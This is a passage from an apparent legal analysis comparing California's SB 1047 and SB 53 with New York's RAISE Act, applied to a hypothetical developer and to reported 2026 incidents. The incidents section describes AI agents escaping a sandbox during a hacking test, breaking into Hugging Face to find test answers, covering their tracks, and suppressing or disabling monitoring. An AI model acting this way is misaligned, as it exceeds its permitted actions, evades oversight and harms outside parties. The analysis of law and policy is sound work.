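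The RAISE Act as passed also allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for the inadequate safeguards or the dangerous release if the state met the conditions on third persons. It did not provide for damages.

| Case | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped test | Violation if careless; $10 million, only with harm or imminent danger | No violation | Violation if the release created an unreasonable risk; $10 million, no harm needed | No violation |
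| Ignored warning | Violation if careless or if the risk was unreasonable; $10 million, only with harm or imminent danger | No violation if Marlow discloses the results; otherwise $1 million, no harm needed | Violation if the risk was unreasonable; $10 million, no harm needed | Same as SB 53 |
| False claim | Violation only if the claim breaks another state law; $10 million, only with harm or imminent danger | Violation if materially false or misleading; $1 million, no harm needed | Violation if Marlow knew; $10 million, no harm needed | Same as SB 53 |
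| Weak framework | Violation if careless or if the risk was unreasonable; $10 million because harm occurred, plus damages | No violation | Violation if the risk was unreasonable; $10 million, no harm needed | No violation unless the framework lacks detail; then $1 million, no harm needed |

The state has to prove knowledge in only one of these sixteen combinations, the false claim under the RAISE Act as passed. In the others, knowledge may still raise the penalty if the amount depends on severity, as it does under SB 53 and both versions of the RAISE Act.

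Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, releasing a model carelessly or recklessly is not a violation unless the developer breaks a promise or a disclosure rule. A company can therefore knowingly release a dangerous model and owe nothing if it is candid about the danger. It can also owe $1 million for carelessly overstating how long it tested a model, even if the model is safe.

### The penalties on one scale

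Marlow is about as small as a company can be and still fall fully under all four texts. The table compares it with a much larger hypothetical developer that spent $2 billion on computing power for one model and has annual revenue of $40 billion. The times in brackets show how long each company takes to earn the listed amount in revenue.

| Text | Marlow, first violation | Marlow, later violation | Larger developer, first violation | Larger developer, later violation |
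|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | $10 million (7 days) | $30 million (22 days) | $200 million (44 hours) | $600 million (5.5 days) |
| SB 53 | $1 million (18 hours) | $1 million (18 hours) | $1 million (13 minutes) | $1 million (13 minutes) |
| RAISE Act as passed | $10 million (7 days) | $30 million (22 days) | $10 million (2 hours) | $30 million (7 hours) |
| RAISE Act as amended | $1 million (18 hours) | $3 million (53 hours) | $1 million (13 minutes) | $3 million (39 minutes) |

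SB 1047's maximum penalties rise with the cost of training. The larger developer's training run cost 20 times as much as Marlow's, but its revenue is 80 times as large, so it would lose a smaller share of its revenue to a maximum penalty.

SB 1047's percentage penalty would not cover a violation that endangers nobody. For such a violation, the original RAISE Act has the highest maximum penalty for both companies.

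### What victims could still claim

The families of the 120 people could still sue Marlow for negligence, because each of the four texts has a clause that adds its duties to those under other laws and preserves existing rights and remedies. Marlow therefore cannot defeat the families' lawsuit just by showing that it complied with SB 53.

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, according to the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan (2026) in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Some states may also treat AI models as products, which would allow stricter rules for some defects, but no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, a defendant cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

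The families are better placed to sue for negligence because their relatives died. Negligence law requires people to avoid causing purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. If Marlow's model had stolen $2 billion by itself, the theft would count as a catastrophe under SB 53, but the victims might have no negligence claim. Ramakrishnan wants courts to close this gap by recognising a duty to take care not to release AI agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them.

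Negligence law may also outlast the statutes because it is harder for the federal government to displace. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in April 2026 that the California and New York laws could be prime targets for the federal campaign against state AI regulation. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, explain that courts are reluctant to find that federal regulation has replaced state tort law unless Congress or the regulator has made that clear.

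### When breaking a statute proves negligence

Under the doctrine of *negligence per se*, an injured person can sometimes use the violation of a statute to prove carelessness. According to Hurwitz and Lu, the statute must usually have been intended to protect people like the victim from the type of harm that occurred. Section 669 of California's Evidence Code creates a presumption of carelessness if the violation also caused the injury. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that it did what a reasonably prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

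Two New York cases show which violations are likely to count as negligence. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), the court treated driving at night without legally required lights as negligence, because the law existed to prevent collisions like the one that happened. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient sued a practitioner who had treated her without a medical licence. The missing licence did not prove that the treatment was careless, because the court required a logical connection between the neglected duty and the alleged negligence.

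Suppose Marlow promises in its framework to encrypt its unreleased model weights but does not, and thieves copy the weights and use the model to injure people. This resembles driving without lights, because encryption is meant to prevent this kind of theft. If Marlow instead forgets to register with New York's oversight office, its violation is more like the unlicensed practitioner's, because registering would not have made the model safer.

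A late incident report cannot have caused the incident it describes, but it might contribute to a later one. If Marlow reports an attack on day 20 instead of day 15 and the attackers strike again on day 18, the victims of the second attack could argue that a timely report would have protected them.

How much a violation proves is less certain, but a company's breach of its own framework is more likely to be evidence of negligence than conclusive proof. According to a commentary on Lawfare, a legal analysis site, breaching a protective statute is often "powerful or even conclusive evidence" of negligence. Hurwitz and Lu add that statutes that leave people flexibility in how to comply, or that create no private right of action, may only inform the court's judgement. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do both. A court might also hesitate to let a company's own promise define the legal standard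 of care, since a company that promised more would then be easier to sue.

Marlow could also argue that these laws are meant to inform the public and the government, not to protect anyone from injury. The families would point to the legislative findings, which refer to public safety and to developers "taking due care", and to SB 53's instruction that courts interpret it liberally.

Negligence per se would have done little to help a victim enforce SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, because the victim would still have had to prove carelessness to show that Marlow had broken that duty. It would have helped more with the bill's strict duties, such as the duty to be able to shut a model down.

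### Frameworks and industry practice as evidence

Even without a violation, a published framework can help a court decide what reasonable care required. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* predicted this use while SB 53 was still a bill, noting that published policies create a public record for later lawsuits. In the skipped-test case, competitors' frameworks could show that the test was known, affordable and quick. Marlow would then have to explain why its own model didn't need the test.

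A court could find Marlow careless for skipping the water system test even if no AI developer ran it, because competitors' practice would not settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without radio receivers missed storm warnings. Judge Learned Hand held their owners negligent even though not all tugboats carried radios, reasoning that an entire industry may be slow to adopt a useful precaution.

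Scholars disagree about how much weight AI standards should carry. *Catastrophic Liability (2025)* argues that developers may breach their duty of care if they ignore guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes having a plan to halt unacceptably risky systems. Hurwitz and Lu are more cautious because, in the decisions they surveyed, following a standard was almost never conclusive and departing from one was rarely enough to prove negligence. They expect AI standards to carry less weight than older ones, which reflect decades of accidents. Their sample was fairly small, but they base their view on court decisions, and it fits the new frameworks in these cases better.

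Citing a standard can give a company little protection in court. In the recent case *Benavides v. Tesla*, the judge let Tesla cite an engineering standard to argue that its driver assistance system required constant human supervision, but the jury still ordered the company to pay more than $240 million.

Marlow's weak framework could therefore hurt it in the families' lawsuit. Following the framework would be some evidence of care. But if the framework listed chemical weapons as a serious danger and then allowed one day of testing, the families could use it to show that Marlow knew about the danger and did little. Marlow's confidential reports to the state might also help the families, because SB 53 does not expressly stop a court from ordering Marlow to hand over its own copies.

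The ignored warning would be even stronger evidence. *Operational Agency (2026)* explains that courts in product cases have long admitted internal safety reports to prove what a company knew or could have foreseen. Negligence law does not excuse people because they sincerely disagree with a good warning. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837, neighbours repeatedly warned a man that his haystack might catch fire. He thought it was safe, but it caught fire and burned nearby buildings, and the court held him liable.

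But a company can avoid creating such evidence by not looking for danger. The testers' email would do Marlow great damage in court, but it would not exist if Marlow had never run the test. Ramakrishnan considers this a basic weakness of tort law, because the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks that only they are well placed to find. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act only partly correct this. Marlow must publish a summary of the risk assessments it carries out under its framework, but it can write a framework that requires very few.

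## What happened when incidents in 2026 tested the California law?

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it by ignoring a promise in the company's safety framework. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the computers of another AI company, but the state said SB 53 did not require a report. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in in November, and the caption of the complaint cites two general laws much older than SB 53.

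### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model in that category could help cause significant damage through hacking, especially if someone automated it or used it at scale.

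Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

OpenAI answered that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need the safeguards. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in a safety report published with the model. According to that report, the safeguards are needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability.

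If the framework requires the safeguards for every model in the high category, and the Midas Project is right that OpenAI left them out, then OpenAI violated SB 53 when it released the model. This is true even if OpenAI sincerely read the framework differently, because the duty to follow a framework has no exception for honest mistakes. On OpenAI's reading, whether it violated the law depends on how autonomous the model was.

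Whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy is hard to establish. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this, and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion that the model lacked this capability, but not a refutation, since a model can beat its competitors and still be unable to work alone for very long.

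SB 53 does not specify how a court should read an ambiguous framework. The attorney general could borrow a rule from contract law, under which courts often read an unclear term against whoever wrote it. OpenAI could reply that a framework is not a contract, and that nobody should pay a penalty for breaking a rule whose meaning was uncertain. That reply is weaker than usual because OpenAI wrote the rule. But if courts always chose the stricter reading, developers would have another reason to write weak promises in clear terms.

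Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel at the campaign group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Calvin had promoted SB 1047 and was not neutral, but also made the more practical criticism that OpenAI had not updated its plan before the release. OpenAI put the condition about autonomy in a report about one model. Adding it to the framework itself would have left much less to argue about.

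OpenAI also told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. That statement was false if the framework did require the safeguards, but the ambiguity would help OpenAI because the ban on misleading statements exempts those that are both honest and reasonable. A court could decide that OpenAI had broken its framework but that its denial was lawful.

Nolan wrote that penalties could run into the millions of dollars. To get that much, the attorney general would have to prove several violations. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

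Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 demands so little. He said a company only has to choose a safety plan, be honest about it and follow it until the company changes it. But even these requirements are hard to enforce when the company and its critics disagree about what the plan requires.

### The attack on Hugging Face

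Hugging Face runs an online platform where people share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with no route to the open internet.

OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's account in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company. It attributed the attack to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not yet released.

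Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. On 16 July, Hugging Face wrote about the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI announced its part in what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

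Hugging Face described more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, but Bonta later alleged that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of *agents*, which are AI models set up to take a series of actions on their own. In July it was still unclear whether the models had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

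The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the attack had something in common with most of them.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | What matched | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, causing death or bodily injury | A break-in at a company that hosts models | Any known tampering with a frontier model's weights; any known injury |
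| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | A cyberattack by models acting without meaningful human oversight | Any known damage near $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Loss of control | Any known injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Models getting around OpenAI's controls | Clear evidence that they did so by deceiving OpenAI |

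In the third row, the simplest case, OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody reported any resulting deaths or injuries. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 still covered loss of control that damaged only property, so it would probably have led to a different answer. Under that draft, OpenAI could have avoided reporting only by arguing that the break-in had not damaged any property.

The second row depends on whether the harm itself must be catastrophic, which the law leaves unclear. If smaller harm is enough, the state still has to show a foreseeable and material risk of catastrophic harm. That would be hard to show for an attack on a model-sharing platform, and easier for an attack on a hospital network or a power grid.

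The fourth row is the hardest to decide, because it does not require any harm. SB 53 excludes deception that occurs in a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's statement that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running therefore seems too broad. If the models also deceived OpenAI to escape its monitoring, the exclusion would not obviously apply. The BBC reported that the agents tried to cover their tracks, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), a summary of news reports. But hiding from Hugging Face is different from deceiving OpenAI, and the deception would also have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

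A later discovery fits the fourth row better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, as Bonta noted in his lawsuit. A court would have to decide whether that was a "deceptive technique" and how much it increased the risk.

A duty to report would have added little to what the public learned about the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53's reports go to the state and can take 15 days, while OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement five days after Hugging Face first described the attack. The narrow definition matters more when there is no outside victim to disclose an incident. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment, and that other developers' silence did not prove their models had remained contained.

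The state's conclusion also applied only to reporting. OpenAI still had to follow its framework, including any promises it made there about internal use. A company can therefore violate SB 53 during an incident it does not have to report.

Wiener, who wrote the law, became less satisfied with it over the summer. In July he told KQED that it was still strong, and described it as a "meaningful and impactful" bill that Newsom would sign. By September, according to Pho, Wiener thought Newsom should have chosen the original version.

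### From a preservation letter to a lawsuit

Other officials considered laws beyond SB 53 almost immediately. On 4 August a group of State Attorneys General (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack. They wrote that the company might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes, and that its products might pose "an imminent risk of substantial and irreparable harm".

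Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. At the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena for information, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company in San Francisco Superior Court. The filing is 31 pages long, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

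The caption of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200 and following) and a public nuisance provision (Civil Code section 3494). He could use both because SB 53 leaves other laws in place.

These laws, unlike SB 53's penalty section, also provide for court orders, and Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works. Lecher (2026) reported in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* that Bonta is also asking for civil penalties. According to the Associated Press, Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he considers dangerous.

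### Unfair competition

The Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the state has to prove only one of these. Despite its name, the law does not require harm to a competitor.

Under the Unfair Competition Law, a practice is *unlawful* if it breaks another law, and the statute adds its own remedies for that violation. Bonta's case could therefore rely on a breach of SB 53 by OpenAI, even though the caption does not cite SB 53.

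*Fraudulent* has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech. The state has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that the company intended to deceive anyone. Suppose a company advertises that it watches its experiments around the clock, but nobody watches them at weekends. The advertisement can break the law even if the marketing staff believed it. SB 53 would exempt the same statement if the staff's belief was also reasonable.

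*Unfair* is the least definite of the three words. California courts have used several tests for it, and in one of them they weigh the harm a practice causes against the company's reasons for it. Applied to a risky experiment, that test looks a lot like negligence, because a court would compare the danger to outsiders with the value of the experiment and the cost of running it more safely. Companies that complained that "reasonable care" in SB 1047 was vague already had to comply with this standard.

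A judge can order a company to stop the practice and to return money it obtained that way. When the state sues, the judge can also impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. In setting the amount, the judge considers how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful, and how much the company can afford.

That maximum is far below SB 53's $1 million, but it applies to each violation, so the total depends on how a court counts them. If a court counted 80 escapes by OpenAI's models as one violation each, the total could reach $200,000. If it found that OpenAI had made a misleading promise about safety to a million customers, and counted each customer separately, the total could reach $2.5 billion. A judge would be unlikely to impose that much, but the older law can threaten a developer with a far larger penalty than SB 53 does.

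### Public nuisance

A nuisance is something that harms people's health or interferes with their enjoyment of life or property. Under California's Civil Code, it is a *public* nuisance if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time. A factory that fills a town with smoke is a typical example. The courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable.

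The main remedy is *abatement*, which means removing the nuisance. Authorised public officials can seek it under Section 3494. Abatement deals with a continuing danger and does not compensate for past harm, so Hugging Face would not receive damages through this claim.

California has used this law against large companies before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court largely upheld a ruling that paint manufacturers had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The companies had to pay into a fund for removing the paint.

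Bonta argues that how OpenAI develops and tests models endangers critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. He has to show a danger to many people, and Hugging Face is only one company, so the complaint also describes other incidents. In these, OpenAI's agents allegedly attacked databases of widely used computer code, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Bonta concludes that any product or service that depends on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk.

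This claim is very broad, and it is harder to prove than the danger in the paint case, where the lead was already on the walls of people's homes. The state would have to persuade a judge that further attacks were likely enough to count as a present danger. Bonta's case is easier in another respect, because the state does not have to trace the danger through any customer. OpenAI ran its own tests on its own computers, whereas the paint manufacturers had sold their products decades earlier and other people had applied them.

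### How the complaint uses fault

Neither law imposes a duty of reasonable care on AI developers, but much of the complaint reads like an argument that OpenAI was careless or worse.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He points out that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and alleges that it knew its models behaved unpredictably and sometimes deceptively. In the paint case, the manufacturers' knowledge was central to their liability for the nuisance. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can win without proving knowledge, but a wilful violation can bring a larger penalty.

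Bonta also treats OpenAI's decision to switch off the filters as evidence of knowledge. By itself, this is weak evidence, because a company has to test a model without filters to learn how dangerous it is, and SB 1047 would have required such tests in many cases. The stronger allegation is that OpenAI switched off the filters without making sure that the sandbox and the monitoring were adequate for testing an unfiltered model.

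Bonta rejects the idea of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He adds that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. If staff saw the signs and carried on, the company was probably reckless, but if nobody noticed them, it was at most negligent. Bonta does not have to say which happened to prove unfair competition, but he would if the law required recklessness.

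Bonta also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies. He uses this failure mainly to argue that the assurances were misleading. It could also be evidence that OpenAI knew what a careful company would do and did less.

This part of the case closely resembles two of SB 53's four violations, breaking a framework and misleading the public. But SB 53 penalises the breach of a published framework, so the state would have to find the broken promise in that document, not just in an internal OpenAI policy. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a promise in a blog post can also count if it was likely to deceive people.

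Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, quotes his complaint that the company answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to detail all the incidents it knew about. A broader reporting duty would have entitled the state to at least some of this information without a subpoena.

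### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions or goals. OpenAI also said it had worked constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. OpenAI considers most of the cases it has found to be low in severity, with little or no impact, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, which cites the Guardian.

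By November, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also said their models had staged similar attacks, according to the BBC report in the same summary. Johnson wrote that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

If that is right, OpenAI may have been no more careless than its competitors. But industry custom is not a complete defence, and it doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own precautions. In the nuisance case, it could hurt OpenAI as well as help it, since a danger that several companies create is greater than one that a single company creates.

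Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in California state court over the same attack, alleging that the company knew hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards. The private suit relies on California's computer crime law, and OpenAI has called it completely without merit, Bot Mutiny reported.

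The allegations in both cases remain unproven. As of 17 November, the BBC and the Guardian had reported no ruling in the state's case and no answer from OpenAI in court. In a newsletter on 22 November, Bonta repeated his claim that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Reports on the suit by Lecher, Johnson and the Associated Press mention no SB 53 penalty for either the attack or the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

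### The same facts under SB 1047

If SB 1047 had been law and had covered both models, the attack would not have counted as a critical harm, because nobody has reported mass casualties or damage near $500 million. But most of the bill's requirements would have applied whether or not a critical harm had occurred.

Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning about it. OpenAI could have argued that the models acted at a user's request, since it had asked them to hack, but it could hardly have denied that its safety controls had failed. The main dispute would have been whether the escape demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The attorney general could have argued that models able to break out and attack a stranger's systems might attack a power grid next. OpenAI could have replied that Hugging Face had stopped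 them. The attorney general's argument seems stronger, because the reporting duty depended on increased risk, not on the damage done.

The duties before release would have given the state limited help, because none of them applied to "reasonable evaluation" and OpenAI was evaluating its models. The duty to make a model's actions traceable would otherwise have been useful, since OpenAI took days to recognise its own models' attack. For the unreleased model, the two sides would have argued about whether the evaluation was reasonable. If Bonta's allegations are true, OpenAI ran a hacking test in a sandbox with known flaws and poor monitoring. That may not have been a reasonable evaluation, in which case the exception would not have covered it. If OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have had to meet these duties for that model before the test began.

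Other requirements took effect before training began and had no exception for evaluations. If OpenAI had departed from its protocol, that would have been a violation even without the attack. The catch-all duty to take reasonable care over other appropriate measures would also have applied.

Much of what Bonta alleges would have been evidence on that last duty. Missed warnings would have counted against OpenAI, while OpenAI's point about other labs would have mattered most when the court compared its protocol with theirs. But SB 1047 would have been harder to use in one respect than the laws Bonta chose, because the state would have had to connect the poorly run test to a risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a misleading promise about ordinary security can be enough.

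The percentage penalty did not require a critical harm. If a violation had led to the theft or damage of Hugging Face's data, OpenAI could have owed up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost. Bonta could also have asked for an injunction under the bill itself, if he could convince a judge that further tests threatened irreparable injury.

SB 1047 would also have changed the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The meaning of OpenAI's framework would still have mattered, because the bill would have penalised developers for not following their protocols. But even if OpenAI had proved its reading correct, the attorney general could still have asked whether a reasonable developer would have released a model with that much hacking ability without the extra safeguards.

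## Should developers owe a statutory duty of care, or only duties to disclose and keep their word?

None of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois makes it a violation in itself to release a model that a reasonable developer would have held back. After the incidents of 2026, several former opponents of stricter rules, including OpenAI and Newsom, wanted more than disclosure. But they mostly proposed testing, outside checks and standards set by the state, and did not ask to revive SB 1047's duty of reasonable care.

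### The case for disclosure

In October 2026, John Bailey, writing for AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, called mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A legislature that listed compulsory tests in 2024 would probably have concentrated on chatbots that answer dangerous questions, and might not have thought of hundreds of agents breaking out of a test and into another company's computers. Under SB 53, a developer that learns of a new danger can rewrite its framework without waiting for a new statute.

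This is a good argument against writing technical details into a law, but a weaker one against a duty of reasonable care, which doesn't specify such details. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the court expected tugboats to carry radios once radios had become useful, without waiting for legislators to require them. Disclosure and reasonable care can both keep up with the technology, but the developer decides what a new situation requires under a disclosure duty, while a judge decides under a duty of care.

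Disclosure violations are also easier to prove. If a large developer releases a model without a transparency report, the attorney general needs little more than the release date and a copy of the company's website. To prove carelessness, the state would need experts to testify about what competent developers do, and the company would hire experts who disagreed. The advantage shrinks when a promise is ambiguous. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the state would first have had to establish what OpenAI had promised.

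Ziosi and colleagues, who wrote the Carnegie guide to SB 53, consider information the main benefit, because developers' disclosures can show officials what a later law should require. Suppose that after three years the published documents show that five of six large developers give outside testers at least four weeks with each new model. A legislature could then make four weeks compulsory, or a judge in a negligence case could ask why the sixth developer allowed only one week. The disclosures would have revealed a common practice, which Meta said was missing in 2024.

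Ziosi and colleagues do not think SB 53 is enough. They write that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI takes over the work of developing better AI. Their admission about incident reporting is the most damaging, because a law meant to produce evidence did not require a report of the attack on Hugging Face. Bailey's "starting point" also leaves room for stronger rules later.

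The state may not learn much from reports alone either. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers and disclosures by AI firms, hacked companies and government evaluators. OpenAI notified European Union authorities about the attack on Hugging Face, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. Without one, officials may learn that a model escaped but not whether the developer had ignored warnings.

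After finishing their work on the Carnegie guide, Cuéllar, who also helped lead Newsom's working group, joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the guide, joined OpenAI. Readers might still discount the guide's praise for an approach that trusts developers, but they have less reason to discount its list of gaps.

### The case for a duty of care

Disclosure works best when the reader is also the person at risk. A passenger who sees a record of bad brakes on the door of a van can take another van, but a pedestrian cannot choose which van comes round the corner. Most victims of the disasters these laws cover would be in the pedestrian's position. When Marlow's chief executive launched a model that had given usable help with a nerve agent in 9 of 40 attempts, an honest summary was enough to satisfy SB 53. Customers who wanted help writing software had little reason to care about those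 nine attempts, and the people an attacker might poison were not necessarily customers.

Two other criticisms of SB 53 are that companies choose their own standard and that the penalties are tiny compared with their revenue. Both are correct, but a legislature could fix either without creating a duty of care, by setting a minimum standard itself or by raising the penalties. In the earlier example, Northfield avoided $9 million in lost sales by releasing its model nine days too soon. If the state had a one-in-three chance of discovering the violation and winning in court, the penalty would have to exceed $27 million to make keeping the promise cheaper than breaking it. The calculation is the same for a breach of a duty of care.

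A duty of care adds a way to penalise careless decisions that no rule or promise covered. Marlow never thought to test whether its model could break into a water system, so it never promised to, and a list of compulsory tests might have missed the danger too. Ordinary negligence law could cover that mistake, but only after somebody was hurt. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the state should be able to act on carelessness before then.

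There is a serious argument against leaving courts to define reasonable care for frontier developers. Judges have worked out what careful driving means over many thousands of cases, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and few of their disputes would ever reach a verdict. A developer might wait ten years for a ruling on how much a filter can reasonably let through. Until then it would have to guess at the standard, and the attorney general could win large concessions just by threatening to sue. SB 1047 reduced this problem by limiting its percentage penalty, but it put no such limits on injunctions.

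MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, came close to accusing developers of negligence. They called the companies' development and testing procedures "dangerously inadequate to prevent foreseeable harm" and noted that the models had attacked outsiders before any customer could use them. But their remedy is more specific than a general duty of care. They want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI research, similar to the rules for other dangerous experiments. A court could then compare a developer's test with a protocol instead of deciding from scratch what a careful test looks like.

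Pho reported that Wiener had concluded by September that Newsom should have chosen SB 1047. The attack on Hugging Face only partly supports that view. SB 1047 would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack because its list of reportable incidents was longer, but the legislature could copy that list into SB 53 without adding a duty of care. The duty would have mattered in deciding whether OpenAI had been careless in how it ran the test.

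Wiener has since won Nancy Pelosi's old seat in Congress. He supports a strong federal regulator, compulsory testing and audits, whistleblower protections and a kill switch, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). These proposals resemble SB 1047's audit and shutdown requirements more than its standard of care. Opponents criticised him because his campaign received more than $3 million from Public First Action, a group that gets substantial funding from Anthropic. However, he held his views on testing and shutdown long before his campaign received that money.

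Anthropic's position has changed more. In 2024 it objected to letting the state sue over safety tests before any harm had occurred. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that it was time to "go beyond transparency". The essay is quoted in *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis of an AI auditing bill for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Amodei wants qualified outsiders to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that did not meet high standards.

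Amodei compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Requiring approval before release would go further than SB 1047, which had no such requirement. It would also make a developer's care less important, because a manufacturer cannot get an unsafe aircraft approved by showing that its engineers were careful.

### OpenAI's request to cover models in training

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI was the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

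A duty to monitor would make it harder for developers to avoid SB 53's reporting deadline by not looking for incidents. Whether a violation required fault would depend on the wording. If the law required developers to monitor every training run, a developer that left a run unmonitored for one weekend would violate it regardless of fault. If the law required "reasonable" monitoring, SB 53 would contain a duty of care, though only for monitoring.

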